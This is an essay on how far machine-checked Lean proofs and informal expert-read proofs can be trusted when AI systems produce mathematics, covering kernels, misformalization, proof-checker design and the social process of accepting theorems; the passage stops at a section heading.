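# Machine-checked proofs and informal AI-written proofs as grounds for trust

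## Formal proofs, informal proofs and what each asks us to trust

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true if certain starting assumptions are. Mathematicians have nearly always written proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, for other mathematicians to read and judge. These proofs are called informal because of their language, however carefully they are written. A formal proof uses an artificial language whose rules are exact enough for a computer program to check every step. AI systems now produce both kinds, including proofs of famous open problems, and the two kinds offer different grounds for believing the result.

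The theorem that the sum of two even integers is even is small enough to prove both ways. In prose:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2s and b = 2t for some integers s and t, so a + b = 2(s + t), which is twice an integer.

A reader checks this version and has to know what "even" means, follow the algebra, and notice that the proof uses two different letters, s and t. If the proof had used a = 2k and b = 2k, it would cover only the case where a and b are equal, and a tired reader might overlook the mistake because the conclusion is true anyway.

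The same theorem in Lean, a widely used formal language, looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨s + t, by omega⟩
```

Everything from `theorem` up to `:=` is the formal statement that, for integers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. The last three lines are the proof. The first two extract the numbers s and t, and the third gives s + t as the number that makes a + b even and uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple equations, to do the arithmetic. A program checks this version and would catch the slip with the single letter k, because Lean would treat the second k as a new number, unrelated to the first, and the last line would fail. A person still has to check the statement. Lean's library defines an integer n as even when n =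 r + r for some integer r, while the prose proof used "twice an integer". Someone has to confirm that these mean the same thing, which takes only a second here.

Lean is a proof assistant. The Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library* describes a proof assistant as software that provides a language for defining objects and for stating and proving their properties, and that checks the proofs down to their logical foundation. Lean owes much of its popularity among mathematicians to Mathlib, a shared library that human experts review. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, any of which a new proof can cite. Lean's kernel is far smaller than Mathlib. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as the small trusted component that must check every proof before it counts.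 Until recently, people wrote formal proofs largely by hand. In autoformalization, an AI system reads an ordinary mathematical paper and writes the formal version.

### From a claim to belief in it

Anyone who believes a theorem because of its proof trusts that several steps went right. With a formal proof, the first step is translating the claim a mathematician has in mind into a formal statement, meaning the sentence in Lean and every definition it uses. No program can certify this step. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, explains that the original claim is informal, so a person has to use her own understanding to compare it with the formal statement. He adds that once a checker she trusts has accepted the proof, she can skip the lemmas and intermediate steps and read only the statement, any outstanding assumptions and the definitions behind it. In the even-numbers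 example, that means two lines of code and the meaning of `Even`.

The source code comes next. It is the text that a person or an AI system writes, and part of it is instructions. The word `omega` in the example tells Lean to search for an arithmetic argument but does not contain one. Lean carries out the instructions and builds a proof term, a complete record of the proof that requires no further search. Authors can write the same proof in different styles, but the kernel still receives a single term to check, as the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain. Lean can also export the term to a file. According to the tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean*, most proof assistants produce proof objects of this sort, which other programs can check independently.

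Exporting is also useful because source code is a program, which can do more than prove things. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. This classification determines how carefully to check them and doesn't depend on what the AI system was trying to do.

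The formal chain ends with the checker and the computer that runs it, including its compiler and operating system. Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in one computer would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent computers would make the same error. A bug in the checking program worried him more, because it would be present on every computer that ran the program. He conceded that believing a machine-checked proof depends on empirical knowledge about the physical world in a way that believing a proof you have followed yourself does not seem to.

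The informal chain is shorter, running from the intended claim to the written argument and then to the reader's competence and attention. The first step is usually safe, since author and reader discuss the claim in the language they already think in. The written argument is less complete than it looks, and the reader needs the competence to fill its gaps from what she knows. Machine proofs, by contrast, contain "not gaps but rather excessive detail", as Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023). In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman adopts the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's picture of a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who withholds belief until compelled. A good reader takes the skeptic's role and raises objections that a good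 author has already anticipated.

Mathematicians check each other's proofs not only by reading them but also by explaining them to other people, in a class or a seminar. *surely you are joking* (2013), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, reports that many supposed proofs failed when someone tried to explain them. All of this checking takes time from people who have little of it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) regard the whole process by which a community comes to believe a theorem as dependent on human attention, which is strictly limited.

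Most people who believe a given theorem have followed neither chain. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) notes that a mathematician often has no access to the proof of a result and must still form a belief about it. Friedman accepts claims that Lean has verified and calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He is right, but so is accepting a theorem because a journal printed it. It is more useful to compare what the authorities had to do in each case and how easily someone else can repeat it. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a formal check and should get the same answer. Rechecking a hard prose proof takes a second expert, who may be no more attentive than the first. However, the formal chain includes a translation that the informal one mostly avoids, and if the translation is wrong, the rest of the chain will certify the wrong theorem.

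### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, turned the formal chain into a practical test in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wrote it for people who meet the phrase in an announcement and want to know what it is worth, particularly when an AI system wrote the code. He asks:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
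2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that very statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it get through only because of a fault in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard's example for the first question is Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. He gives a short Lean definition that appears to express the theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and the equation holds when a, b and c are all 0. The definition still compiles. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended claim is a misformalization. This one is fairly harmless, because nobody could complete a proof of it. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be worse, because someone might then prove it.

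The mismatch can also be much more obvious than a stray zero. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a large collection of new results, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

Code compiles if Lean can process all of it without an error, and checking this can take a powerful computer. The AI company Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long. He put it in a sandbox in case the code did something destructive, and his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine.

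The third question arises because a large body of code may contain the right statement in one place and prove something subtly different in another. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement on an AI-written proof of that conjecture about prime numbers, shows how to settle it. Volunteers stated the conjecture in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the 17 million lines of new code matched that statement exactly. To address the fourth question, the volunteers exported the proof and ran it through several checkers besides Lean's own kernel.

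Only the first question requires mathematical judgment. In principle, anyone with suitable tools, and sometimes an expensive computer, can answer the other three. But Buzzard reported in mid-November that for many of the OpenAI papers nobody had yet answered all four, though he had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail.

### Truth, meaning and understanding

A theorem can pass all four tests without anyone understanding why it is true. Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants from the proof: assurance that the theorem is true, assurance that it is the intended theorem, or an understanding of why it holds.

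Pollack separated the first two as "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?", and held that explanation has no bearing on whether a formal proof is correct. Explanation can still help a reader see that the formal statement expresses what its author says it does. *Why do we believe theorems?* draws a similar line between proofs as a means of conviction and proofs as stores of mathematical knowledge. Many mathematicians care more about the knowledge. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with a remark by the geometer William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in OpenAI's results, they would do many further things with them, some of practical value. They could do much less with only a certificate that the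 results are true.

An expert who reads a good prose proof closely tends to learn what the claim is, become convinced of it and see why it holds, all at once. Perhaps this is why people so seldom needed to distinguish the three. A machine check on its own shows only that the proof is correct. Checking that the formal statement means what was intended takes a separate and usually smaller effort, and understanding why it holds may come much later. In their statement on the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the theorem's statement and its proof within a day of the proof's release, and said they looked forward to work that would help explain the new ideas.

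Understanding is lost because no person wrote the proof or has read it, not because the proof is in a formal language. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, thinks that formalizing a theorem by hand, to the standard of Mathlib, gives perhaps the deepest possible understanding of it, because it forces the author to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it. He uses autoformalization for a different purpose, to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct. An AI system's prose proof that nobody has read is worse than an unread formal proof, because it also gives no assurance that the theorem is true.

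### Why the question became pressing

For decades, formal proofs took so much work that mathematicians rarely had a real choice between the two kinds. Hales's theorem on the densest packing of spheres, the Kepler conjecture, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines to formalize. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem with an AI system that still needed human guidance whenever it got stuck. A year later Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines, took 11 days. AI formalization has reached ordinary research too. Taylor, who describes himself as probably the worst student in the Lean course he attended, found that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI-written code had formalized his papers correctly.

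The supply of new theorems grew as fast. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the news in mid-2025 was that AI systems had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis had been resolved. OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 papers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company put the average result at roughly three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, which is less time than a careful referee can spend on a few pages.

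More than half of those papers came with no Lean code, so readers had to check the proofs before they could believe them. For the rest, people still had to check that the formal statements matched the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that no one had yet confirmed this.

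## The case for a small proof checker

People who favor formal proofs argue that no one needs to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is a separate job from finding it. Finding one may take insight, luck or an enormous amount of computing. Once a formal proof is finished, checking it is routine, whoever or whatever found it. A short program can do the checking, and experts can read that program closely enough to trust it.

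Lean's creator, Leo de Moura (2026), tells his audience in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that they need not trust him or his automation: "You only need to trust the small kernel." For Hales, formal proofs serve a larger aim, the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn compared a program that finds proofs to an automated professor and one that checks them to an automated student. The professor does the harder work but can choose the topics, while the student has to work through whatever is presented.

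Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, point out that provability is undecidable, whereas being a proof of a given statement is decidable. No program can correctly report, for every statement, whether it has a proof. But a program can always determine whether a supplied proof is valid, because the proof has finitely many steps and each must follow one of a small number of rules. A checker can also be used to search for a proof, very slowly, by going through every possible text in order of length and stopping at the first valid proof of the statement. The search will end if the statement has a proof and run forever if it doesn't, and nobody watching can tell which is happening.

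Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) argue in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that no program of fixed size can prove everything, so programmers keep adding features to their provers, which grow large and ugly. A checker only has to verify the proofs it is given, so it can stay small and simple.

### Keeping the proof or throwing it away

A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, as Barendregt and Wiedijk define it, if a small program can independently check its proofs. The assistant must therefore output the whole formal proof, which may take up megabytes, and the rules must be few enough for a small program to apply. Anyone who doubts that the proof is valid can then run a checker they trust, or write one. pqnelson's *On Kernel Size* quotes the 1997 passage in which Barendregt named the criterion. He wanted proofs to be public and the checking program to be simple enough for a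 person to verify "by hand".

The idea comes from Automath, the system de Bruijn began to design around 1966. In Automath a proof is an object with a type, just as a number is. Suppose a theorem states that q(x) < 5 for every real number x with p(x) > 3. To apply it to a + b, an author gives the machine a + b, whose type is "real number", and an earlier proof whose type is "proof of p(a + b) > 3". The machine checks both types in the same way, without having to distinguish numbers from proofs. In the early 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting tested Automath on Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis*, and the system checked all of it. De Bruijn recalled having trouble with memory but never with speed.

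The computer scientist Robin Milner also ran short of memory, but he solved the problem differently. In 1972 his proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and stored proofs filled it up. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep only the theorems. The program carries out each step of a proof and then discards it.

Milner's solution, now called the LCF architecture, prevents faulty code from passing off an unproved statement as a theorem. It uses a special data type for theorems that only one protected module can create. The module offers one function for each rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems A and B and returns the theorem "A and B". The rest of the system, however large or badly written, can call these functions in any order, but the programming language gives it no other way to make a theorem. *LCF +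 Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the promise in the preface to Edinburgh LCF that "all values of type thm must be theorems", whatever procedures a user defines.

Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, compared the two designs from long experience with Isabelle, which descends from LCF. He grants that de Bruijn's design lets someone who absolutely distrusts a proof write their own checker, whereas an LCF system produces no certificate, so a skeptic has to trust its kernel. His objection to de Bruijn's design is storage, since proofs have grown as fast as computers and can still exhaust their memory. After a fault in Lean's kernel had let through a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, criticized stored proofs more strongly. He compared keeping them to towing a spare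 car everywhere on a trailer, and said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

De Bruijn called systems that fill a gap and then discard the proof "black box systems", and thought them slightly unethical. There is also a more practical reason to keep an AI-written proof. To recheck a theorem in an LCF system, a skeptic has to run the author's code again, because nothing else is left of the proof. A stored proof term is data, which a checker can read without running anything the author wrote. Paulson's complaint is about how often a second check finds anything, which is a fair but separate question.

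### A kernel at work

Lean follows de Bruijn and hands its kernel a complete proof term. The theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p" has a term short enough to check by hand:

```lean
theorem swap : ∀ p q : Prop, p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

`Prop` is the type of propositions, and `∧` means "and". The proof is a function that takes two propositions p and q and a proof h of p ∧ q, and returns a proof of q ∧ p. In Lean, a proof of any "if … then" statement is a function that turns a proof of the premise into a proof of the conclusion.

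The term uses three facts that Lean already has. For any propositions a and b, `And.left` turns a proof of a ∧ b into a proof of a, `And.right` turns it into a proof of b, and `And.intro` combines a proof of a with a proof of b into a proof of a ∧ b. They correspond to the three rules for "and" in Barendregt and Wiedijk's list of the rules of logic. An author may leave out which propositions a and b stand for, but Lean fills them in before the kernel sees the term. The body of the function then reads `And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)`, and the kernel works out its type from the inside:

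| Step | Expression | Its type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `p`, `q` | `Prop` | The function takes them as inputs of this type |
| 2 | `h` | `p ∧ q` | The function takes it as an input of this type |
| 3 | `And.right p q` | `p ∧ q → q` | Put p for a and q for b |
| 4 | `And.right p q h` | `q` | It needs a proof of p ∧ q, and h is one |
| 5 | `And.left p q h` | `p` | It needs a proof of p ∧ q, and h is one |
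| 6 | `And.intro q p` | `q → p → q ∧ p` | Put q for a and p for b |
| 7 | `And.intro q p (And.right p q h)` | `p → q ∧ p` | It needs a proof of q, which step 4 supplies |
| 8 | `And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)` | `q ∧ p` | It needs a proof of p, which step 5 supplies |
| 9 | `fun p q h => …` | `∀ p q : Prop, p ∧ q → q ∧ p` | The inputs come from steps 1 and 2, the result from step 8 |

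Finally, the kernel compares the type in step 9 with the formal statement and accepts the theorem because they match. If the author had forgotten to swap the two halves, `And.intro q p` would have received a proof of p in step 7 where it needed a proof of q, and the kernel would have rejected the term. The check doesn't depend on what p and q mean or why the author expected the proof to work. An LCF system would prove the same theorem with a few calls to its protected module and keep only the result.

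*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. It describes the core of Lean's logic with just six kinds of expression: variables, constants, functions, applications of functions, "for all" types, and sorts, which are types of types such as `Prop`. The little theorem and its proof use all six. In principle, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would use the same six, many millions of times.

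### What makes real kernels larger

In the table, the type the kernel needed and the type it got were always the same string of symbols, but usually they differ. Lean has a basic proof called `rfl`, which establishes that anything equals itself. Lean also accepts `rfl` as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, because the kernel computes 2 + 2 and gets 4. Two expressions are definitionally equal if they agree once the kernel has unfolded definitions and carried out computations. A few special rules also make expressions definitionally equal. For example, any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal.

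Barendregt and Wiedijk use the name "Poincaré principle" for the policy that an equation needs no proof if an algorithm can check it. Without it, a stored proof would have to record every step of every computation, and the four color theorem alone requires a computer to examine 633 configurations, involving millions of cases. They admit that putting an algorithm in the checker strains the de Bruijn criterion, but consider it justifiable because the basic steps of computation are simple too.

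Some of the code in a kernel is there for speed. Lean defines a natural number as zero or the successor of another natural number. De Bruijn mentions the product 239 × 4649 = 1111111, whose answer would take more than a million successors to write down. Lean 4, the current version, therefore has arithmetic for large numbers built into its kernel, and users have to trust that code as well. Carneiro also notes that the search for definitional equality would never end on some contrived terms, so a practical checker stops at a set limit. His own allows 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for all of Mathlib. Stopping early is safe because it may make the checker reject a valid proof but can't make it accept an invalid one.

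Inductive types take up much of the rest. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. The kernel generates the principle of induction from that list. A statement then holds for every natural number if it holds for zero and carries over from each number to the next. "And" is also an inductive type, with `And.intro` as the only way to build a member.

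The kernel has to examine these definitions because a bad one makes the whole logic contradictory. For example, Lean's kernel rejects a type Bad whose members are each built from a function that turns any member of Bad into a proof of a falsehood. If the definition were allowed, applying the function inside a member to that member would prove the falsehood. This works for any member, so it defines a function from Bad to the falsehood, which is what an author needs to build a member. Applying that function to the new member would then prove the falsehood outright.

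Mathematicians and programmers also want more elaborate definitions, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. Lean 3 translated these into simple inductive types before they reached the kernel. According to Carneiro, the translation was inefficient and did not cover every case, so the designers of Lean 4 made the kernel handle these definitions itself. He reports that some soundness bugs came with the kernel's new features.

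Paulson thinks Lean's designers did not need to build inductive types and recursive functions into the kernel. Isabelle and related systems derive both from a few axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot introduce a contradiction. He borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison of theft with honest toil, because Lean's designers postulated what others derive, though he admits that the toil is like breaking rocks. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two systems in the LCF tradition, to anyone who cares most about soundness. This is a serious criticism of Lean, but it supports the general case for small checkers because Paulson wants an even smaller kernel.

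### How small a checker can be

Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest useful checker for proof-carrying code, in which a stranger sends a program with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. They assumed the stranger might be hostile and might have studied the checker for weaknesses, which makes their setting close to that of someone who receives a proof from an AI system.

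Their trusted base was 2,668 lines long. Of these, 803 were the checking program, written in C. More than half of the program, 428 lines, only read in the text of the axioms and definitions. Type checking and the test for equality, which the table above illustrates, took up 167 lines. The other 1,865 lines of the trusted base stated the axioms of the logic and the meaning of "safe", and most of those described how the processor carries out its instructions. The program used no library code, and it compiled to about 3,900 machine instructions. Appel and colleagues thought that a person could read all of these to check that the compiler had not corrupted the checker, though it would be tedious. The small checker was still fast, taking 9.4 seconds to type-check a proof of 287,285 lines on a computer of the time.

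Even Appel and colleagues added 55 lines to their checker for arithmetic on whole numbers, because the alternative was millions of lines of extra axioms. Lean's kernel contains many more such additions for convenience. It is several thousand lines of C++ and handles twelve kinds of expression, where the bare theory needs six. An expert can still read a program of that size, but it takes much longer than an afternoon.

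A small proof checker can still contain bugs. Appel and colleagues cite a rate of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, their own trusted base would contain about one, and a Java system with 200,000 trusted lines would contain more than sixty. The comparison is rough because checkers and browsers are different kinds of program. The main benefit of a small checker is that people who look for its bugs have some hope of finding them.

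### Trusting the logic

A perfect checker would be useless if the rules it enforced led to a contradiction, because every statement could then be proved. Lean's rules are a version of the calculus of inductive constructions, a type theory. Most mathematicians rely instead on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Hales traces both approaches to Russell's 1901 paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The axioms of set theory provide no way to form that set, and in type theory describing it is a syntax error.

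Hales reassures mathematicians who are used to sets by citing a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between set theory and type theory. The translation into type theory represents a set as a tree whose branches are its members, each of which is also a tree. The axioms of set theory then become theorems about trees. The translation into set theory replaces each type with a set, each function with a set of input–output pairs, and each proposition with a set that has one member if the proposition is true and none if it is false. A proof of a falsehood in the type theory would then give a member of the empty set, so the type theory is consistent if the set theory is.

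The set theory has to be somewhat stronger than ZFC because types in Lean have types of their own. The type of natural numbers belongs to the universe `Type 0`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. A set that represents a universe must be so large that the usual ways of building new sets from its members never lead outside it. This requires an inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that cannot be reached from smaller sets, either by taking all the subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. ZFC cannot prove that inaccessible cardinals exist, unless ZFC is inconsistent. Higher universes need more of these cardinals, but any one proof mentions only finitely many universes. Carneiro therefore showed that Lean's logic is consistent relative to ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, where n can be any finite number.

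Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino (2026) strengthened the connection in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. They proved that Lean's logic and set theory with inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be written in this language, so anyone who accepts that this set theory proves only truths about numbers has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic when it yields a proof of the hypothesis.

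These results have gaps. Carneiro's consistency proof was for Lean 3. It does not apply directly to Lean 4, which changed inductive types and definitional equality, though he expects the main results to hold. He also reports an error in a technical lemma of his 2019 thesis. Several supposed theorems about Lean's typing rules are now only conjectures, and some of them are needed to prove that a type checker for Lean works correctly. The consistency result still stands because it can be proved without the lemma. Confidence in Lean's logic therefore depends partly on prose proofs, which can contain mistakes.

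If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that this holds for every system of this strength. He constructed a sentence G which states, in effect, that the system cannot prove G. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, and the system can prove that implication. So if it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that G has no proof. That is what G states, so the system would have proved G and would be inconsistent. De Bruijn did not think much was lost. He wrote that when someone tells a doubtful story, our doubts should not disappear because the narrator claims to be absolutely sure, and that it is better to have support from someone else.

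ZFC cannot prove its own consistency either, so a prose proof that relies on it carries nearly the same risk. The formal proof also assumes the inaccessible cardinals, which set theorists have studied for about a century without finding a contradiction. The logic is probably the safest of the things a Lean user has to trust.

### What the checker leaves to people

A successful check shows only that the formal statement has been proved, so people still have to read that statement and the definitions it uses. In Appel and colleagues' system, the axioms and definitions that people had to read were more than twice as long as the checker.

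In advanced mathematics the imbalance can be greater. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Buzzard reports on the Xena Project blog that the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system, and that he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. Paulson recommends writing formal proofs that people can read, partly because a wrong definition tends to show up when the steps don't follow the expected reasoning, but this helps only if someone reads the proof.

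## The case for proofs read and judged by experts

Mathematics was reliable long before machines could check proofs. David Hilbert defined formal proof about a century ago, but Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article that strictly followed the definition. Engineers and scientists still depend on many theorems, nearly all of which became accepted because people read the proofs, questioned them and used the results. Defenders of informal proofs think this process tests more than a proof checker can, and that mathematicians would lose a lot by giving it up.

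### How theorems earn belief

The classic statement of this view comes from computer science. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked program verification, the practice of formally proving that a program does what it should. Its advocates wanted programming to become more like mathematics, but De Millo and colleagues replied that they had misunderstood mathematics, where a proof is "only one step in the direction of confidence".

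In the other steps they describe, a mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues at a blackboard and rethinks it if nobody believes it. A draft circulates, referees read a polished version, and after publication reviewers examine it more slowly for the reviewing journals. Readers who accept the result restate it in their own terms and often find new proofs. By 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers that Gauss alone proved at least half a dozen times. Other people generalize the theorem or use it in longer proofs, and every use that leads to no contradiction adds some confidence. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing into set theory in 1964, hardly anyone understood his proof. Belief in the proof grew as others reinterpreted forcing in algebraic terms and found more uses for it.

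Few theorems get this much attention. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate of 200,000 new theorems a year and say that mathematicians ignore most of them. The social process therefore gives strong evidence for theorems that many people use and rather little for the rest.

Expert reading sometimes cannot settle a question. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group who proved contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the Americans. De Millo and colleagues take the episode to show how little a proof does for confidence on its own. It also supports using proof checkers, since at least one of the two contradictory proofs must have contained a step that a checker's kernel would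 have rejected.

Their forecasts about machines turned out badly. They thought fully automatic verification was out of the question and that no machine would ever report "VERIFIED" for a real program. AI systems now write formal proofs that run to millions of lines, and Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, finds engineers newly excited about verification, mainly because AI has made it easier and because AI agents write programs that their users don't understand. The 1979 paper also objects that nobody can paraphrase or adapt a proof that nobody can read, so people must believe it blindly or not at all. Making formal proofs easier to produce does not remove this objection, though "blindly" is too strong, since a doubter can still recheck the proof and study its statement.

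### Reading for ideas

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston describes how experts read. In a familiar field, he looked for the thoughts "between the lines" of a paper. Once he saw the idea, he often felt he could write out the details more easily than he could follow the paper's version. He compared this to plugging in a new toaster without reading its 16-page manual. He admitted that people are usually not very good at checking formal correctness, but thought them quite good at sensing where a proof might be weak. He believed mathematics is reliable because of this critical thinking about ideas.

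If he is right, a slip in the details need not matter much. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg quote a definition of a "fixable" proof as one whose errors experts could easily correct without substantial new mathematics. Bessis gives a reason to expect most human proofs to be fixable. He writes that published research is full of bugs, but that they tend to stay contained because the author was following a meaningful idea that almost always pointed in the right direction. A kernel rejects a proof with one bad line even if the argument is good.

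Thurston's example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe based on its main ideas, long before they could check the details. They were right in the end, but the first version had a serious gap. Wiles fixed it only in 1994, with the help of a former student, and until then nobody could be sure that he could fix it.

Thurston was partly defending himself. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), the article he was answering had criticized his own work on geometrization, a theory of three-dimensional shapes whose proof he never fully published. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wrote that article, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be very careful about generalizing from his own experience.

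The best evidence against relying on this kind of reading comes from another exceptional mathematician. In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) describes two errors in his own published work. The first was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which became part of the basis for motivic cohomology, a theory that brings methods from topology into algebraic geometry. From 1993, several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found the mistake in 1999 or 2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be repaired, but a weaker one was enough for every application, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

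So the error was fixable, as Bessis would predict. But it went unnoticed through years of seminars until someone checked the argument line by line.

The second error was worse because the theorem itself was false. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published it in 1989. In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave an argument that it could not be true, but he could not show where their proof went wrong, so other mathematicians could not tell which side had made the mistake. Voevodsky believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013. Other researchers stopped using it, which limited the damage, but no one challenged him or Kapranov. Voevodsky blamed a system of trust based on reputations. He said that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

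Nautilus counts these as two errors in about 60 papers and calls that "not a bad margin". The true number of errors could be higher, since few papers get a reader like Deligne.

OpenAI's October release is a more recent test of whether flawed proofs can be fixed. According to Leech and colleagues, the company repaired 14 proofs and withdrew three within four days. The Xena Project attributes the three retractions to a sign error, in papers that had no Lean code. Most of the known faults were therefore fixable here too, but an error as small as a wrong sign was fatal. A reader who finds an error can't tell whether it is fixable until someone has tried to repair it.

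### Shared meanings and missing definitions

Readers of a prose proof share its author's language, so they need not worry about misformalization. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's announcements. In May 2026 the company announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. That same day, five mathematicians published a version they had verified, and the result entered the literature within weeks. In August the company published ten results with complete Lean proofs. Four weeks later, people were still disputing whether the formal version of one of them meant what was intended. These cases show that a formal proof can take longer to settle a question than a readable one, but two cases are weak evidence of a general pattern, since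 the disputed problem may have been harder to state.

However, experts can use the same word with different meanings. DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, give the example of Euler's formula, by which the number of vertices of a polyhedron minus its edges plus its faces is always 2. Euler assumed that a polyhedron had no holes or cavities. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed another hundred years to agree on a definition that excluded such cases. DeMillo and Lipton use the story to warn that Lean's definitions may contain similar surprises. The warning is fair, but the confusion over Euler's formula arose entirely in prose, and anyone stating the theorem formally would have had to decide at the start which solids counted.

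Prose has a clearer advantage in new fields, whose definitions are not yet in any library. An author can introduce an object with a picture and a few sentences and leave the exact definition for later. Thurston expected that formalizing mathematics would force its practitioners to spend much of their time on international standards commissions, arguing about compatible definitions. Mathlib's reviewers now do some of that work, but new research needs definitions they have not yet reviewed. El Louadi counts 218 definitions that the ten August results introduce themselves instead of taking from a community-vetted library.

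An expert still has to read such definitions. The formal statements in the August release are short, at 55.6 kilobytes, and the proofs are about 379 times as long, at 20.6 megabytes. But whoever reads the statements has to know both the field and how to read Lean, and few people do.

### What the reader gains

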